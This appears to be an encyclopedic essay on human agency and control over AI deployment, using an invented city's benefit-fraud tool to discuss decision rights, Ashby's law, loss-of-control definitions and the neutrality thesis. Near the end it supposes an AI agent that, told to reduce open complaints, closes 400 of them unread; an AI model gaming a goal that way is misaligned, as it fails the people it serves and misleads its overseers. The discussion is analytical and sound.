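# Human agency and control over how AI systems are deployed and directed

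## What agency and control over AI mean

Human agency and control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a subject in ethics, law and public policy. It concerns who decides whether to build an AI system, what to use it for and when to stop it, and how far those decisions take effect. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a chatbot and a program that ranks welfare claims.

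Agency is the capacity of a person or group to form their own aims and act on them with real effect. Control is the ability to set attainable goals, change them, and reliably achieve them. A tenant who forces a vote on her landlord's new face-recognition cameras exercises agency, but she does not control whether the cameras are installed unless she can reliably win such votes.

### Eight decisions about one system

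The life of an AI system includes at least eight decisions, though people often speak of deploying AI as one act. The decisions are to build, train, release, buy, permit a use, configure, supervise and stop. The United Nations' 2025 Human Development Report called for human agency across a system's whole life, from design to deployment, according to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* (2025). As an example, a hypothetical city pays housing benefit to 10,000 households and wants software to flag claims that look fraudulent.

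Control over an AI system starts with the developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it. Suppose managers at a software company decide to build a tool that detects fraud in a city's benefit claims. With the same data and staff, they could have built one that finds households who qualify for benefit but have never claimed it. Nobody in the city has a part in that choice. The engineers then train the model on past claims, and somebody has to decide which of those count as fraud. If they count every case in which a city took money back, the model will learn to flag honest mistakes as well as forged payslips. After testing, the company decides whether the error rate is low enough to release the product, who may have it, and whether the contract forbids certain uses.

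The city's procurement officers buy the tool. That makes the city the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. The legislature, a data-protection regulator and the city council together determine what the city may do with the tool. They might allow a high score to move a file up the queue for review but not to stop a payment. The benefits department then configures the software, including the threshold score at which it flags a claim. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and the tool flags 200 claims a month with the threshold at 90 and 1,500 with it at 70. An official who chooses 70 instead of 90 puts another 1,300 households under suspicion every month, and may well think of the threshold as a technical setting.

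A caseworker supervises an AI tool when she opens each file it flags, sees the score and decides whether to investigate. Her manager decides how many minutes she may spend on each file. The caseworker can drop a single case, the head of department can switch off the tool, a court can forbid it and the developer can withdraw it. Law and contract determine which of them holds stop authority, the recognised power to halt a system rather than just advise someone else to halt it.

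The claimant is an affected person, someone whose life the system's use changes whether or not she uses it herself. Her only decision has been to apply. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives her a right, with limited exceptions, not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Agency*, an organisation that does use such a system must let her ask for a person to step in, give her side and contest the result. These rights apply late, after other people's decisions have limited what anyone can still change. By reading files more carefully, a caseworker can catch some of the errors that result from a bad definition of fraud in the training data, but she cannot correct the definition. Someone with the real power to halt the tool, however, can end the effect of every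 earlier choice from that day on.

### Agency, menus and formal authority

Rutgers AI Ethics Lab treats agency as a practical matter that depends on decision rights, usable controls, the ability to get an explanation, and some way to appeal or override an outcome. A claimant who receives a letter announcing an investigation without a reason still has the right to appeal, but she can make little use of it because she does not know what to dispute.

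Agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it as a profile of seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of each possible action, deciding, planning while monitoring oneself, learning from results, and doing all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place on a reef ranks low on these capacities, as does a robot vacuum cleaner. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task through many steps of its own, ranks higher, though Chai and Railton add that for now people set most such systems' goals and let them choose sub-goals and plans. A driverless taxi, for example, chooses the route to a destination its passenger has set.

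Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, does not go even that far. For Margaryan, an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and machines can currently do none of these things. Margaryan argues that when agency seems to pass to machines, it actually passes to the people who design and control them. The disagreement is partly about what the word "agent" means. On either account, the city's fraud tool does not control its own purpose, and a claimant with a complaint should go to the same offices. The dispute matters more for systems that choose their own intermediate steps, because approving a goal does not mean approving each step towards it.

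Groups can be agents too. *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency (2016)* sets out three conditions for agency that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed in 2011. An agent has beliefs, has desires or preferences, and can process both and act on them. On their view, companies, trade unions and governments can meet all three conditions. The invented city council meets them because it has reports, resolutions, and a procedure for turning reports into resolutions. The 10,000 households do not meet them at first. Each household has beliefs and wishes about the fraud tool, but they have no shared procedure for choosing an aim or acting on it until some of them form an association.

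Forming one's own aims is the half of agency that is easiest to overlook. Suppose the city asks residents whether the threshold should be 70 or 90, they choose 90, and the city complies. The residents had a real effect, but nobody asked them whether to screen for fraud at all, or whether to spend the money on finding people the city underpays. Political scientists have long regarded control over which questions get asked as a form of power. E. E. Schattschneider, whom Mallinson (2024) quotes in lecture slides on agenda setting, ranked defining the alternatives above every other instrument of power. Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, recalls that Schattschneider thought the struggle over what to fight about was the most basic political conflict, and that Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz drew attention in 1962 to the issues that never reach the agenda. Nobody sets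 all of their own options, but residents have agency, rather than just a choice, if they can add an option and have the council take it seriously.

Influence is weaker than control because it is less reliable. A newspaper story might embarrass a council into pausing an AI tool, but the editor cannot rely on the next story doing the same.

Formal authority is harder to tell apart from control, because it looks so much like it on paper. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide from effective control over decisions and build a small model of how the two part company. A superior and a subordinate choose one project from several that look alike until somebody studies them. The superior learns what they are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If she has the information she picks her own favourite. If she lacks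 it she accepts his, because a blind choice could land her with something much worse. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α is the share of that value she can expect from his. Put E at 0.1, e at 0.9 and α at 0.6. She then makes the choice in 10% of cases and he makes it in 81%. In the remaining 9% neither knows enough and nothing happens. She ends up with 0.586 of B, where full knowledge would have brought her all of it. She could have overruled him at any time, and given what she knew, she was right not to.

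In the model, overload and urgency both shift real authority down the hierarchy. The model describes people with their own interests, which a fraud score doesn't have. But the mechanism requires only that a decision-maker knows less than her source and has reason to think the source is usually good enough. A busy head of department using a vendor's software fits that description well.

### What control requires

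Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that many people who write about losing control of AI never define control. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and the winner of a fair lottery does not control the draw, because they could not win reliably.

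Control in this sense is primarily people's ability to decide what they want and then get it, rather than control over a machine. Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goal the "entity" and the means of reaching it the "system", which can include people. The city's system for paying the right households consists of caseworkers, letters and an appeals office as well as software.

Chin and colleagues' definition is awkward in one respect, because it lets the goal-setter and the context determine what counts as plausible and reliable. A claimant who has given up on getting an explanation and now aims only to hand in her forms on time may therefore count as being in control, because she reliably achieves that aim. Only the concept of agency takes into account where her aims came from and who made them so modest.

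Chin and colleagues name four things an entity needs, one of which is the ability to set and reset its goals. Suppose the city sets out to cut fraud and discovers after a year that most flagged households made innocent mistakes. If it can switch to preventing mistakes, it keeps control of its larger aim, which is to spend the benefit budget properly. An expensive system built for the old goal can make that switch very hard, even when everyone agrees on it.

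It also needs a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again to see what the intervention did. Sensing is always partial. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that cuts routes based on data from its timetable app, although elderly passengers hardly appear in that data. A city makes the same kind of error if it counts the money it recovers but not the payments it stopped by mistake. Careful decisions afterwards will not correct this kind of error.

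A control system also needs enough variety, meaning the range and strength of its possible responses. A heating system must be powerful enough for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however accurate the reading. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in practice. If a boiler's owner has set it never to run at full power, its effective variety is lower than its intrinsic variety.

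Finally, the goals of subordinate people and parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goal they serve. If a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for each parcel delivered, but measures delivery by barcode scans at the address, a driver may scan the code and keep the parcel. Tighter alignment, however, reduces the variety of possible responses. A city that binds its caseworkers more tightly to a rulebook leaves them fewer ways to handle a case no one foresaw. Chin and colleagues therefore treat the balance between alignment and variety as something an organisation has to keep adjusting.

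### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The requirement of variety goes back to W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a game played on a table of outcomes, where each row is a possible disturbance and each column is a possible response. The regulator responds after detecting the disturbance, and the outcome is the cell where that row and column meet. The regulator's goal is to keep outcomes within an acceptable set, ideally producing the same outcome every time.

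Suppose a regulator has 3 possible responses to 12 disturbances, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The same outcome can then result from at most 3 disturbances, one for each response. The 12 disturbances therefore produce at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes, whichever responses the regulator chooses. With r disturbances and c responses, there are at least r/c outcomes. Ashby also writes the law in logarithms, which turns the division into subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. In this example, the minimum is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or 4 outcomes.

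The benefits office might face twelve kinds of problem with a claim, such as a late payslip, two people sharing a name, a couple separating or a landlord misstating the rent. The city wants the same result every time, with the right sum reaching the right household on time. If caseworkers can only pay, hold or investigate, and each response leads to a different result for each kind of problem, households will see at least four different results, at most one of which is what the city wanted. Adding a fourth response, such as phoning the claimant, lowers that minimum to three.

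The assumption about columns matters because in real offices one response often has the same result for several kinds of trouble. Ashby allows for this. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes becomes r/(k·c), so with k at 2 the city's four outcomes fall to two. A poor choice of responses will leave more outcomes than this minimum, and a lucky arrangement may leave several that are all acceptable. Ashby points out that no experiment could overturn the law, since it concerns how entries can be arranged in a table. An investigator still has to find out what the table looks like in each actual case.

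A regulator's control is also limited by its capacity to receive and pass on signals. If the caseworker has twelve possible responses but sees only a red or a green light, a fixed rule for answering the lights lets her use only two of them, and the minimum goes back up to six.

Ashby distinguishes the regulator from the controller, who sets the target the regulator must hit. The better the regulator, the more completely the controller determines the outcome. If a council sets the target and its caseworkers and software do the regulating, better software gives more control to the council, but not necessarily to the caseworkers.

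### Three hard cases

Suppose a data-protection office can lawfully order the city to switch the tool off but receives no error rates, complaints or files. It has aims, a right to decide and a powerful means of intervening, but no way of sensing what happens in the benefits office. Its decision cannot depend on what happens there, so it either forbids everything or permits everything. Aghion and Tirole would expect it to permit what the city proposes, for fear of doing worse. The office therefore has formal authority without control. Its legal power is still somewhat useful, since it may deter a careless official and could be used to demand the missing records. But the office lacks information, and a second power to ban would add nothing. Better information would also have a drawback, because in Aghion and Tirole's model a superior who knows more overrules subordinates more often, and they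 then put less effort into finding things out for themselves.

With the threshold at 70, one clerk has to clear all 1,500 flagged claims in a month of twenty working days. She handles 75 a day, at about six minutes each, and confirms every recommendation. She is entitled to refuse, so her intrinsic variety is intact, but her effective variety is one. In Ashby's game, a player who always makes the same move leaves as many outcomes as there are disturbances, so all twelve kinds of trouble reach the households unchecked.

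Suppose the tool happens to be right every time. The households do well, but the clerk has contributed nothing, because the result would have been the same without her. Her record alone does not prove this, since a clerk who read every file and was ready to refuse might also approve all 1,500 if they all deserved it. The two clerks' records would differ only if the tool made a wrong recommendation. Standards such as meaningful human control are meant to require the careful kind of clerk. Under that standard, a system must respond to human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands them.

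The opposite case is a group that never touches the software. Some claimants form an association whose only aim is that no household loses a payment before a person has heard its side. They persuade the council to make that a rule. Volunteers sit in on hearings and collect complaints. When the department starts to describe suspensions as "delays", the association notices and gets the council to change the wording. It has no say over the threshold or the training data and could not explain how the model works. It is still in control with respect to its own goal, as long as it can keep this up, because it senses, decides and intervenes, and can respond when the department changes tactics. If it had won the rule once, in an election year, and then watched it lapse, it would have had influence but not control.

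Chin and colleagues illustrate indirect control with a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock without directing each sheep. Similarly, a delivery company uses routes, schedules and bonuses to get parcels delivered, but leaves the driving to the drivers. Some theorists object that this is not control. Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that nobody can command a social system from outside, only disturb it and see how it settles. Chin and colleagues reply that these critics recommend watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, which is very close to their own idea of indirect control. This reply is persuasive when shaping the conditions reliably produces the intended result, but otherwise the critics' description is correct.

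### Whose control, and at what level

Nobody has absolute control. People can fail to reach an attainable goal, the control loop can break down, a disturbance can occur that no one can respond to, and people who act on another's behalf keep some power for themselves. Ashby applied his law to dictators and wrote that Hitler's own capacity to regulate Germany was no more than one man-power. Anyone who regulates more than that does so through other people, and has to worry about their goals.

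Most real control falls somewhere between that of a clerk who lets through twelve outcomes and that of an ideal regulator who lets through one. Control also varies by party. When a driver steals the truck and its load, control passes from the company to the driver. Control can also be lost at one level and kept at another. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, so its crew would have lost control of part of the ship but kept control of the voyage, but the iceberg opened five. Similarly, a city can lose track of single claims and still meet its budget for a while.

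One party can lose control over AI without another gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. A fault at one of these companies, for example, could cause many organisations to lose control at once.

A real case resembles the invented city. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag high-risk benefit applicants. The software discriminated against certain groups, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Chin and colleagues class this as misalignment between the software's apparent goal and the intended one, though they only infer what the software was optimising and qualify the claim with "presumably". The classification also depends on whose intention one starts from. If officials wanted accurate findings, they had lost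 control of their own system, and better training data or closer checking might have restored it. If they wanted to recover as much money as possible, the system worked fairly well for them, and only someone with the power to change that goal could have fixed the problem. In either case, the accused families had lost control over their own affairs.

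## Whether AI can be good or bad in itself

Two people can agree on every fact about the Dutch benefits software and still disagree about whether the software was bad or officials made bad use of an ordinary statistical tool. The second opinion rests on the neutrality thesis, the claim that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its uses deserve moral judgment.

Much of the trouble comes from the words "in itself", or "inherently", which can mean at least four things. Calling a technology inherently bad might mean that it is bad in every use, which a single good use refutes. It might mean that the technology does harm in most of its likely uses, which can be true despite many exceptions. It might also mean that the technology reflects its makers' values, as a park bench with bars across the seat reflects a wish to keep homeless people from lying down. Or it might mean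 that the technology requires a certain political order, because nobody can run it without putting power in a few hands.

Whether the invented city's fraud tool is bad in itself depends on how the question is read. It is not bad in every use, since the department could use the same scores to find households that need help with their forms. It probably tends towards harm in a department under pressure to save money. It carries values if the engineers counted every repayment as fraud. It requires a central file on 10,000 households, but no particular form of government.

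### Pitt's argument for neutrality

Most philosophers of technology reject the neutrality thesis, the view that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, but many other people take it for granted. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) cites Noam Chomsky, who compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry applied the same idea to software in 2018, writing that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself".

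Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, is one of the few to have argued for the thesis at length. His 2014 essay takes its title from the gun lobby's slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An artefact carries values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
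2. Nobody can identify values empirically from an artefact.
3. So artefacts either carry no values at all or carry them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt never openly defends the first premise. Miller traces it to Pitt's pragmatism, the view that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it makes a practical difference. A value that nobody could ever detect in a bridge would presumably make no practical difference.

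Pitt supports the second premise by defining a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. He then imagines a critic trying to find the value in a drawing of a road bridge. The critic can point to the number that gives the bridge's height, but the drawing is full of numbers, and nothing marks that one as a prejudice. Finding a value in a trained AI model looks even harder, since the model is a file of perhaps billions of numbers and nobody could identify the one that means suspicion. Pitt also asks whose value an artefact would carry, since his university's football stadium represents prestige to the president but a professional career to the players.

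Pitt's conclusion allows that artefacts may carry values, but only in a trivial sense. He argues that every human decision involves values and that any artefact results from many decisions. If that is enough for an artefact to carry values, then everything people make carries them, and the claim is hardly worth stating. His position is therefore milder than the slogan. He can condemn an official who orders a cruel design and the engineers who draw it, and denies only that the structure itself is cruel.

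### Values and functions

Miller disputes the first premise, arguing that values built into a design often work best when nobody notices them, as when a passer-by takes the bars on the bench for armrests. Heyndels also rejects neutrality but thinks this objection fails, because a value can be hard to identify, or visible only to someone who reads code, without being unidentifiable. That seems right, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the second premise.

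Under Miller's proposed test, an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The bars on the bench are a good candidate, because they keep people from lying down and a bench without them seats people just as well. Pitt could answer that bars help older people to stand up. The test would then be inconclusive until someone found out why the council ordered the bars. Council minutes and suppliers' letters can settle that, so the question is empirical.

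Heyndels thinks Pitt has described the wrong kind of object. A physical description can include a hammer's mass and shape but not whether it is a bad hammer, because that depends on what hammers are for. Artefacts have functions, and researchers routinely identify functions, as biologists do for hearts and historians do for buildings by searching archives. Some functions come from the designer and others from later users. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but that use became part of why people kept making it. Artefacts can also have functions that nobody intended. In 2009, a widely watched video showed an HP camera tracking a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels thinks such a product works against fairness, whatever its designers intended, because it adds to an existing inequality.

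Pitt could accept all of this about functions and still deny that the bench itself has values. Records in the archive may show that a council wanted homeless people gone, but that intention belongs to the council. Heyndels nearly concedes this, writing that the values in artefacts derive from what people intended or culpably failed to notice. The remaining disagreement is then largely about whether to call the bench itself hostile or only the instrument of a hostile council.

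Miller gives two reasons for caring about that quarrel. One is durability, which is a good answer to the charge that the quarrel is trivial. A built thing stays as it is even after people change their minds. The New York subway is still inaccessible to many disabled passengers, because fixing that now would mean digging up much of the system. In 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal partly with 1970s computers that read 8-inch floppy disks. The people who built such old systems have usually left, and their successors often don't know why the code works as it does. A city that buys a fraud model trained on a bad definition of fraud may be in the same position ten years later.

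The other reason concerns the Nazi death camps. Miller follows the philosopher Eric Katz, who showed that the camps' furnaces had extra chambers to speed up the work and did not keep each person's ashes separate. If the evil is in the design, Miller argues, nobody may build such a thing even in an emergency as extreme as a zombie plague, whereas someone who thinks objects are neutral would have to weigh its good uses against its bad ones. This is less convincing, because someone who thinks the evil lies only in people can still refuse ever to build a gas chamber, since every foreseeable use is murder.

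### Technologies that favour or require a kind of power

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, made two claims in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* The first is that choosing one design over another can settle who gets what. The second is that some technologies can hardly exist without a particular arrangement of power. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command because no state can leave the question of who may set it off to open debate. Pitt might reply that the hierarchy comes from people's fear of accidents and theft, not from the uranium. That is true, but any group that owned a bomb would have the same fear and need much the same hierarchy.

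A technology can favour an outcome without requiring it, and without anyone intending harm. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, gives an economic explanation of one of Winner's examples, a mechanical tomato harvester. The machine was worth buying only for farmers who grew enough tomatoes. Those farmers sold more cheaply, the market price fell, and small farmers had to pick more tomatoes by hand to earn the same amount. As a result, tomato growing became concentrated in large farms.

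Winner's best-known example does involve deliberate harm, but historians dispute it. In the last century, Robert Moses built parkways on Long Island with stone bridges over them. According to Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, former chief engineer Sidney Shapiro told Moses's biographer Robert Caro that Moses had ordered low bridges to keep city buses, and the poor black and Puerto Rican passengers he expected on them, away from Jones Beach. Caro published the story in 1974, and Winner based his example on it.

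The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that all parkways of the period had low bridges, though he also called Moses a "structural racist". Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the historian Thomas Campanella later compared the heights of 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the time, and found that Moses's were substantially lower. The eastbound average was 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Campanella also pointed out that early American parkways excluded all commercial traffic, including buses, for the sake of the scenery.

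On Miller's test, a low bridge embodies a value only if nothing else reasonably justifies its height. The ban on buses could provide another justification, since a builder might go low on a road closed to buses simply to save stone. But the other parkways also excluded buses and had higher bridges, so an innocent explanation would have to show why thrift or taste led only Moses to build so low. The measurements support Shapiro's story without proving it. If the story is true, the bridges made the exclusion harder to reverse, because a later official can easily repeal a ban. Heyndels notes that, under the strict neutrality thesis, no artefact could ever carry a value, so even an imaginary bridge would do as a counterexample. The history matters for finding out how often real builders design values into what they build.

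### Bad results without bad users

Morrow examines a different version of neutrality, which concerns effects. It holds that an invention can do harm on balance only if its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if a person deserves condemnation merely for having it, as with a wish to see some ethnic group oppressed. Even gas chambers count as neutral by this standard, because their horrors depended on vicious people. Morrow tries to show that an invention can lead ordinary, decent, well-informed people to do harm on balance.

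He argues that technology changes what people do by changing how much money, time and effort their options take. A theatre lover who lives three hours from New York goes to local shows. When a fast train cuts the trip to one hour, she starts going to Broadway, though her tastes haven't changed. The same mechanism has worse results in fishing. Crews with traditional gear find it hard to empty a large fishery, but industrial gear makes it easy, and a crew that holds back alone gives up its catch without saving the fish.

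A small invented example shows how the sums work. Ten firms sell to the same customers. A firm that writes a long personal letter to every customer gains 5 in orders. Each such mailing also makes customers a little less willing to read anybody's post, which costs each of the ten firms 1, the sender included. While staff have to write the letters, the mailing costs 6 to produce. The sender ends up with 5 − 6 − 1 = −2, so nobody does it. Then a language model brings the cost down to 1, and a firm that sends the letters gains

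5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

When n firms send letters, each sender ends up with 4 − n and each firm that abstains with −n. A firm that starts sending raises n by 1, so it gains 3 whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore send, and each ends up with 4 − 10 = −6. A firm that stops alone drops to −9. Mailings were always bad for the group, since each brought in 5 and did 10 of damage. The language model only lowered the cost of production below 4, the point at which sending becomes profitable for a firm. Competing AI companies may face a similar payoff structure.

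Morrow argues that the firms' refusal to make a sacrifice for the common good does not make them vicious, because morality does not demand endless sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice achieves almost nothing. And if limited selfishness is a fault, nearly everyone has it, so blaming it is like blaming a toxic insecticide's effects on the human body's vulnerability to poison. He says the same about impatience. Television made an evening at home more immediately rewarding, and people gave up clubs, sports and music lessons that would have done them more good over the years.

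John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is only partly persuaded. He thinks a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. This is plausible, but some blame is not enough to rescue the thesis. The ten managers might each deserve a mild reproach and still have behaved decently last year, when letters were expensive and their characters were the same.

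Morrow's argument does not make the language model bad in itself, because the harm comes from combining a cheap technology with a particular set of owners and rules. Suppose one owner buys all ten firms. A mailing now brings her 5, costs her 1 to produce and does 10 of damage to her own business, so she never sends it, even though she has the same model. Danaher adds that falling costs can also help people cooperate, because cheap monitoring makes agreements easier to enforce. If the ten firms were separately owned but could detect every mailing and agreed on a fine of 4, a firm would lose 1 by sending one, and they would all stop.

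Pope Leo XIV takes a position that fits this result fairly well. In his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, he holds that technology is not inherently evil but is never neutral. The encyclical appeared on 25 May 2026, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026). The two claims are compatible as long as "inherently evil" means bad in every use and "neutral" means free of any value or tendency. The word "never" goes further than Miller or Heyndels need to go, since critics of the neutrality thesis can allow that many artefacts are neutral. Heyndels remarks that neutrality becomes much harder to defend once "technology" includes the organisations and people around a device. Leo's "never" is easy to accept in that broad sense, but it is more doubtful when applied to every single object.

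### Knives, nuclear weapons and face recognition

The kitchen knife is an obvious difficulty for the view that technology is never value-neutral. Miller quotes the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who compare a knife with a sea dike. Keeping water out is so closely tied to keeping people safe that one can hardly describe the dike's function without mentioning a value. A knife's function is to cut, which serves almost any purpose, and using one doesn't require a chain of command. Morrow says that a knife makes both cooking and stabbing easier, but that its likely uses are mostly good because people cook far more often than they stab.

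Guns are harder to classify. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that a gun turns the person who picks it up into a potential gunman. Miller carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat army job and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later. Because experiences differ so much, a claim about what guns tend to do needs data on what people in given circumstances do with them.

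Nuclear weapons come closest to being bad in themselves, though perhaps not in the strictest sense. A government also uses a bomb when it keeps one in a silo to deter an attack, and people who believe that deterrence has prevented wars will say that not every use is bad. The case is strong on the other readings of "bad in itself". Engineers design the weapon to destroy on a huge scale, and it comes with the chain of command that Winner describes. Morrow lists it among the classic collective action problems, because any one country could become a great power by building an arsenal, and the danger to everyone grew as more countries did so. Pitt would still say that the bomb contains no values, but he could also support a complete ban.

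The readings give different answers about face recognition. It has harmless uses, such as unlocking one's own phone. Some systems have failed to recognise darker-skinned women, which Heyndels treats, like the HP camera, as a harm that nobody may have intended. Developers can reduce that harm with better training data. But a system that recognises everybody equally well is also more useful to a landlord or police force that wants to know who was at a tenants' meeting. Morrow's question about cost is useful here, because watching a crowd used to take many officers many hours, and software greatly reduces that labour. Whether that does harm depends on who holds the cameras and the list of names, and what rules bind them. The technology therefore favours whoever already has the cameras and the names, though it does not require a police state.

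### Models that can refuse

Like a knife, a general-purpose AI model can be used for good or harm. The same model can help a tenant write to her landlord and help a swindler write to the tenant. But developers train many models to refuse some requests, which a knife cannot do. Such training is one kind of usage restriction, a limit on what a system may be used for. Contracts and laws can also impose these restrictions.

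Suppose testers send two models of the same size the same 200 requests for help with forging payslips. One model complies 190 times and the other 10 times. The users, their intentions and their words are identical, so the difference must lie in the models. As Pitt would expect, nobody could find this difference by reading the numbers in the models' files, but anyone can measure it by sending the models requests. If the developer's only reason for training the second model to refuse was to prevent fraud, the model also passes Miller's test. This is better evidence than the bridges offer, because a tester can compare two models directly instead of relying on what an engineer told a biographer.

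Pitt could reply that the values belong to the staff who decided what the model should refuse. This is persuasive as a claim about responsibility, but less so as a defence of judging only how a model is used. The same attempted use succeeds with one model and fails with the other, and a buyer has good reason to prefer one of them before anybody has used either.

A model's refusals can be harmful. A model might refuse to explain to a claimant how to contest a fraud finding because it was trained to avoid the whole subject of benefit fraud. A censor could have a model trained to refuse questions about an election. Some dispositions may also be unintended. If a model gave shorter and worse answers to people who write in broken English, that would be more like the HP camera's unintended flaw than the bench's deliberate design. A model's values are also less durable than concrete, since anyone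 who has a copy of its weights and knows how to retrain it may be able to remove its refusals.

According to Danaher, neutrality would fail outright if technology acquired preferences of its own and acted on them. Whether a trained disposition counts as a preference is the same dispute that Chai and Railton have with Margaryan over the word "agent". A practical difficulty arises before that dispute is settled. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and it closes 400 of them unread. She wanted nothing vicious and did not know what it would do. Under Morrow's definition, the technology is still neutral because her ignorance accounts for the harm. Danaher worries that the clause about ignorance makes neutrality too easy to establish, and he would count only blameworthy ignorance. If the manager had no way of knowing, her character and knowledge explain very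 little about the closures, and the model's disposition explains a good deal. Pitt would point out that people trained, tested and sold the model, and an inquiry would have to ask them whether their tests ever included a task that was this easy to cheat on.

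## Whether the good-or-bad question diverts attention from choices

An inquiry into the 400 unread complaints could finish its work without anyone deciding whether AI is good or bad. Some writers think the good-or-bad debate gets in the way of such inquiries. Their claim is the diversion argument: debating whether AI is inherently beneficial or harmful draws attention away from the choices that determine its effects. Versions differ, but most rely on some or all of these premises:

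1. AI's effects depend mostly on choices that people make.
2. Attention is limited.
3. Talk about inherent benefit or harm takes up attention that would otherwise go to those choices.
4. Such talk also makes people feel powerless, or excuses those who decide.

Suppose the invented city's council holds a two-hour public meeting about AI. People spend 100 minutes on whether AI will cure cancer or end civilisation. That leaves 20 minutes for the fraud tool, and time runs out before anyone discusses the threshold. This is the crowding-out described in premises 2 and 3. The problem described in premise 4 would remain even if the meeting had no time limit. Residents might still go home believing that machines will settle everything, and the head of department might still explain a wrongful suspension by saying that AI makes mistakes.

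### What to ask instead

As head of the UN Development Programme, Achim Steiner made this argument in his foreword to UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), the overview of that year's Human Development Report. He complains that headlines, policies and debates fixate on what AI might achieve in some distant future, "utopian or dystopian". He calls these views deterministic, disempowering and misleading, because people are shaping the future now through their decisions about design, development and deployment. He also writes that believing AI alone can solve poor countries' problems invites complacency, when many of those problems persist because people have failed to act on solutions they already have.

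Steiner wants people to ask what "we" should choose, but in the invented city "we" includes both the engineer who decided what counts as fraud and the claimant whose only decision was to apply. Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford University, had already asked a sharper question in the journal *Nature* in 2020: how does AI shift power? She objected that words like "good" and "fair" are broad enough to fit almost any system. A fraud tool with identical error rates for every ethnic group could pass a test of fairness and still give the benefits department new power over 10,000 households. The scholar Kate Crawford made a similar argument in an MIT Technology Review interview, *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*. She hoped people would drop "AI for good" and look at who is in control.

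A third version of the argument came in response to an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Its letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's authors, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023). They wrote that it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasised utopia or apocalypse. They argued that language about powerful digital minds "misattributes agency", because the people who build a system are accountable for it, not the system itself. They asked who is answerable for exploiting workers, taking data and producing synthetic media. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and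 model architectures, and the people most affected to have a say.

The petition changed the subject less than this suggests. According to the extract in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), its signatories asked whether to automate away fulfilling jobs and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. The Stochastic Parrots authors quoted and agreed with the point about unelected leaders. Both groups were discussing decisions, though they disagreed about which ones were urgent and whether the feared systems were real.

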